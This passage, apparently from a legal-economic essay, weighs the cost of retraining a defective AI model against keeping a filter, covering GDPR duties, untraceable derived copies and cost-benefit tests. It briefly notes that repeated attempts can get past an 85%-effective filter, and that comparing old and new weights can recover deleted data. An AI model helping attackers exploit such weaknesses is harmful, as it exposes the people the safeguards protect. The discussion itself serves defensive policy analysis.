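Staff are the next large expense. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that research and engineering staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing several leading models. Retraining should need fewer people than the original development because the developer already has a method, but engineers still have to find the cause of the defect, correct the data and monitor the run.

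Testing costs much less than computing. At an assumed $200 an hour, the 1,700 hours that Anthropic's testers spent trying to get past its filter would cost $340,000. A new model needs many other tests, including some by specialists in biology and hacking, but testing is still likely to be a small part of the cost of retraining. The time it takes matters more than the money, because a developer cannot finish testing a model until it has finished training it.

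Training time depends on how many chips the developer can spare. A run of 69 million chip-hours takes about 116 days on 25,000 chips, or 29 days on 100,000. OpenAI told the Munich court that training a new model takes about six months. A developer that retrains therefore usually also has to pay for a filter in the meantime.

The rent already includes electricity, so a court should not add the electricity bill to it. If each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.3 kilowatts, the run uses about 90 million kilowatt-hours, roughly what 8,500 American homes use in a year. The developer does not pay for the pollution from generating that electricity, so a court could consider it separately.

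### Firms that built on the model

Retraining a model can disrupt organizations that did not cause the defect. Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft letters to patients and has spent months adjusting its instructions to suit that model. The retrained model may follow those instructions differently, so the hospital has to test its letters again. A firm that fine-tuned the old weights has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new ones.

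Developers often replace their models anyway, and the hospital would have had to do this work eventually. The cost of retraining should therefore include only the added cost of doing it sooner and at short notice. That added cost is small if the developer was going to retire the old model in two months, but much larger for a firm that needs a regulator's approval before changing its software.

The table lists these items for a model at Anthropic's upper figure. All the amounts except computing are invented to show roughly how the items might compare.

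| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 69 million chip-hours at $2 | $140 million |
| Staff | 100 people for six months at $500,000 a year each | $25 million |
| Testing | Internal tests and outside specialists | $5 million |
| Filter during retraining | Same filter as in the comparison below | $8 million |
| Disruption to customers | 5,000 firms at $10,000 each | $50 million |
| Total | | $228 million |

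The developer pays for everything in the table except the last item, which falls on its customers. A developer deciding for itself whether to retrain may ignore that item. A developer arguing against an order to retrain has a strong incentive to exaggerate it, so a regulator would do better to ask the customers.

### Copies and derived models that nobody can trace

A developer may also be unable to find all the models that contain the defect. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) is named after models that other people have derived from an original without leaving a clear trail. For example, one company might fine-tune the original, a second merge the result with another model, and a third build a product on that. Each usually knows only the company it dealt with directly, so someone who finds personal data in the final product may never learn which model the data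 came from.

The developer's duties under the GDPR, and the cost of meeting them, depend on how it distributed the weights:

| How the developer supplies the model | What it has to do after a repair | Practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| As a service on its own computers | Replace one model | None beyond the repair itself |
| To chosen companies | Tell each recipient, unless this is impossible or disproportionate, and in the French regulator's view send the new version | Moving very large files and making sure recipients use them |
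| To the public | Take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about an erasure | Nearly impossible to reach everyone |

Grasshoff and colleagues point out that people have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times. They also note that the legal duty to take reasonable steps after publishing data applies to erasure but not to correction, so a person like Arve Hjalmar Holmen has less help in getting a false statement corrected than in getting it erased.

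They suggest that published models could include an update mechanism, as ordinary software does, but doubt that anyone could enforce its use. An update would also do little for a model several steps removed from the original, because new weights for the original don't change the derived model, which its owner would have to rebuild.

Publishing a repaired version can create a new danger, because someone who has both the old and the new model can compare them to work out what the developer removed. According to Grasshoff and colleagues, researchers have recovered deleted training data this way with high confidence, and the danger exists even when the removal was exact. A company that hosts its model can make the comparison harder by withdrawing the old version, but this isn't possible if it has already published the old weights.

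Retraining prevents less harm when copies of the defective model stay in use, but it costs just as much. If half of the harm comes from copies that nobody will update, retraining can prevent at most half of it. A developer should not count the harm from those copies, however serious, as a reason to retrain. It should look for other ways to limit that harm, such as warning the people at risk.

### Retraining compared with a filter

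All the figures in this one-year comparison are invented except the cost of retraining, which is the $140 million computing bill. A filter costs $8 million and prevents 85% of the harm. Retraining costs $132 million more and prevents another 14% of the harm, for a total of 99%.

The table applies two tests. Judge Hand's test weighs added cost equally against added benefit. The gross disproportion test sets a higher limit on added cost, assumed here to be three times the added benefit.

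| Expected harm in a year | Share the filter prevents | Added benefit of retraining | Added cost | Even balance | Cost up to three times benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 85% | $5.6 million | $132 million | Fails | Fails |
| $600 million | 85% | $84 million | $132 million | Fails | Passes |
| $1 billion | 50% | $490 million | $132 million | Passes | Passes |

In the second case, retraining would cost $140 million and prevent $594 million of harm. The filter would prevent $510 million of that harm for $8 million, so only the remaining $84 million, rather than the full $594 million, is a reason to retrain.

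Retraining that stops 99% of the harm achieves the aim better than a filter that stops 85%. Retraining is therefore "necessary" in the legal sense in all three cases, and the comparison determines only whether it is excessive.

The general rule is that retraining passes if

ΔC ≤ k × ΔE × H,

where ΔC is the added cost, ΔE the added share of harm prevented, H the expected harm and k the permitted ratio of cost to benefit. With the 85% filter, retraining passes an even balance once the expected harm reaches about $943 million, and passes at three to one from about $314 million. With the 50% filter, those figures fall to $269 million and $90 million. The quality of the filter therefore matters as much as the price of chips, and it is usually easier to measure.

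Whether retraining passes in the middle case depends on the assumptions. On the fuller bill of $228 million, retraining costs $220 million more than the filter alone, which is still within the three-to-one limit of $252 million. At October's price for completed rentals, the added cost rises to about $270 million and retraining fails. It also fails if half of the harm comes from copies that neither remedy reaches, even counting only the computing bill, because the added benefit drops to $42 million.

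A better light repair can also change the result. If the developer spent another $2 million on fine-tuning, and this and the filter together prevented 95% of the harm, retraining would cost $130 million and add only $24 million of benefit. A regulator should compare retraining with the best combination of cheaper measures, rather than with the first one the developer installed.

The 99% figure is the least certain because it depends on the developer knowing what caused the defect. If the developer is only 60% confident of the cause, and retraining achieves nothing when the developer is wrong, retraining alone would prevent about 59% of the harm on average, which is less than the filter prevents. If the developer also kept the filter in place, retraining would add about $50 million of benefit in the middle case, rather than $84 million.

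One year may also be the wrong period. If retraining takes six months, the developer has to rely on the filter until then, and retraining adds only half as much benefit in the first year. Retraining a model that stayed in use for three years would bring more benefit for the same expense, but few leading models are used for that long.

### Falling costs as a reason to review a refusal

A refusal to retrain that is reasonable this year may not be reasonable next year, because developers keep finding training methods that reach the same level of ability with fewer operations. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated this gain at about sixfold a year by putting many tests of AI models on a single scale and comparing models across time. At that rate, a computing bill of $140 million falls to about $23 million after a year.

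Retraining would then cost about $15 million more than the filter. In the middle case, retraining would easily pass an even balance. Even the first case, with only $40 million of expected harm, would narrowly pass at three to one. If a regulator lets a developer keep a filter because retraining is too expensive, it should therefore set a date to review the decision.

The sixfold figure does not apply equally to every retraining. It measures progress in reaching a given level of ability, so a developer gets the saving only by adopting new methods, and the replacement will differ from the old model in more than the defect. Many improvements also work much better in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a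 run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A small company retraining a small model may therefore save far less than a leading laboratory.

The other costs may not fall at all. If staff, testing, the filter and disruption still cost $88 million, the total would fall from $228 million to $111 million, which is about half the original amount rather than a sixth. That reduction is still enough to change some decisions.

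Falling costs also give a developer an argument for waiting. A sixfold yearly gain makes computing about 14% cheaper each month, so delaying a $140 million run by one month saves about $19 million. In the middle case, retraining would prevent about $7 million of harm a month. On those figures alone, the monthly saving exceeds the monthly harm for about seven months. But the developer would keep the savings while other people suffered the harm. A regulator that accepted the argument could reasonably require the developer to compensate those people during the delay. It should also set the retraining date in advance, because otherwise the developer could make the same argument every month.

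### What the sum leaves out

Some lawyers would reject the comparison when the defect is unlawful personal data. Juliussen and colleagues, whom Grasshoff and colleagues quote, argue that a person can demand full retraining under Article 17 of the GDPR because it is the only method with a proven guarantee. If they are right, and the French regulator is wrong to accept cost as a reason to refuse, the comparison might help an authority set a deadline but could not justify leaving the data in the model.

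The comparison also breaks down when nobody knows the probability of a disaster. Suppose a model might help someone cause $1 trillion of damage. With the 85% filter, retraining passes at an even balance if the yearly probability is above roughly one in 1,000, and at three to one if it is above one in 3,200. If experts' estimates run from one in 100 to one in a million, the calculation can support either choice. It still narrows the question to whether the probability is plausibly above one in 3,200, which is easier to discuss than an exact figure.

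An average success rate is also misleading here. If each attempt independently has a 15% chance of getting past a filter, someone who makes ten attempts has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. A filter that prevents 85% of careless misuse might therefore stop very few determined attackers. For a catastrophic ability, the developer should judge a filter by the share of skilled attackers it stops, not the share of requests it blocks.

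A developer's records probably understate harm to people who don't use the model. The developer can count complaints and cancelled subscriptions, but Holmen could have been the subject of the same false story in many conversations without ever hearing of them. Money is an awkward measure of what happened to him. Suppose the $40 million in the first case stands for 2,000 people falsely accused of crimes, at $20,000 each. Retraining would spare 280 of them, at about $470,000 per person. The choice is still difficult when stated this way, but a judge can see what the developer is asking those 280 people to accept and can ask whether $20,000 was a fair value.

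### Whether a rich developer may plead cost

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A $140 million retraining run would equal about 31 hours of spending at that rate, so it would be very unlikely to ruin a company of that size.

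The developer could still claim that the run would be a waste. A company may be able to afford a measure that does too little good to justify its cost, and spending $132 million to prevent $5.6 million of harm is a poor use of money whoever pays. The same chips and engineers might prevent more harm if the developer used them to test its next model. Guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a company's ability to afford a precaution as irrelevant to the assessment of its cost, so rich and poor companies alike must take justified precautions but need not pay for grossly disproportionate ones.

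Data protection law gives more weight to a company's wealth, because authorities may consider financial feasibility and California's rules mention the size of the business. A start-up with $20 million in cash might therefore persuade a regulator to accept a filter instead of retraining where Anthropic could not. That seems fair as long as the filter works. If it doesn't, the start-up's lack of money is a reason to take the model out of service, which costs little, rather than leave other people exposed to it.

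### Difficulties of the developer's own making

Retraining may also be expensive because of how the developer chose to build the model. Suppose it kept no checkpoints and no index of its training data, so its only effective repair is a new run at $140 million. With both, it could have repeated just the later stages for $20 million. A court could use the lower figure in the comparison, reasoning that the developer should not benefit from its own lack of preparation. In the middle case, retraining would then cost $12 million more than the filter, for a benefit of $84 million, and the developer would lose.

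That is fair only if a careful developer would have prepared. Suppose the preparation would have cost $3 million and saved $120 million if a defect of this kind appeared. If the chance of such a defect was 10% when training began, the expected saving was $12 million and the developer should have spent the money. If the chance was 1%, the expected saving was $1.2 million and skipping the preparation was reasonable, even though the defect appeared. The court has to judge the chance as it looked when training began, which is difficult once the defect has appeared.

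Some preparations, such as storing checkpoints, cost so little that it is hard to excuse skipping them. A full checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes up roughly 14 terabytes, including the extra numbers needed to resume training. At a typical price of $20 per terabyte a month, storing 100 checkpoints costs about $340,000 a year. Developers have a good reason to decide against sharded training, however, because it can make the model worse. A developer may also have had a good reason to delete its training data, if it did so to protect the people in it.

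Grasshoff and colleagues warn of a similar problem with developers that say they cannot identify a person inside a model. The claim is often true, but if regulators accept it too readily, developers can use it as a general way to avoid requests. A regulator could ask how the developer tried to find the person and whether it gave up a means of doing so that a careful developer would have kept.

A developer that publishes a model's weights knows that it will be unable to recall them, and no court order can change that. A court can decline to order a recall and still make the developer pay for harm that the copies cause, if publishing the weights was careless. The prospect of paying would influence the developer most before release, when it can still choose to host the model itself.
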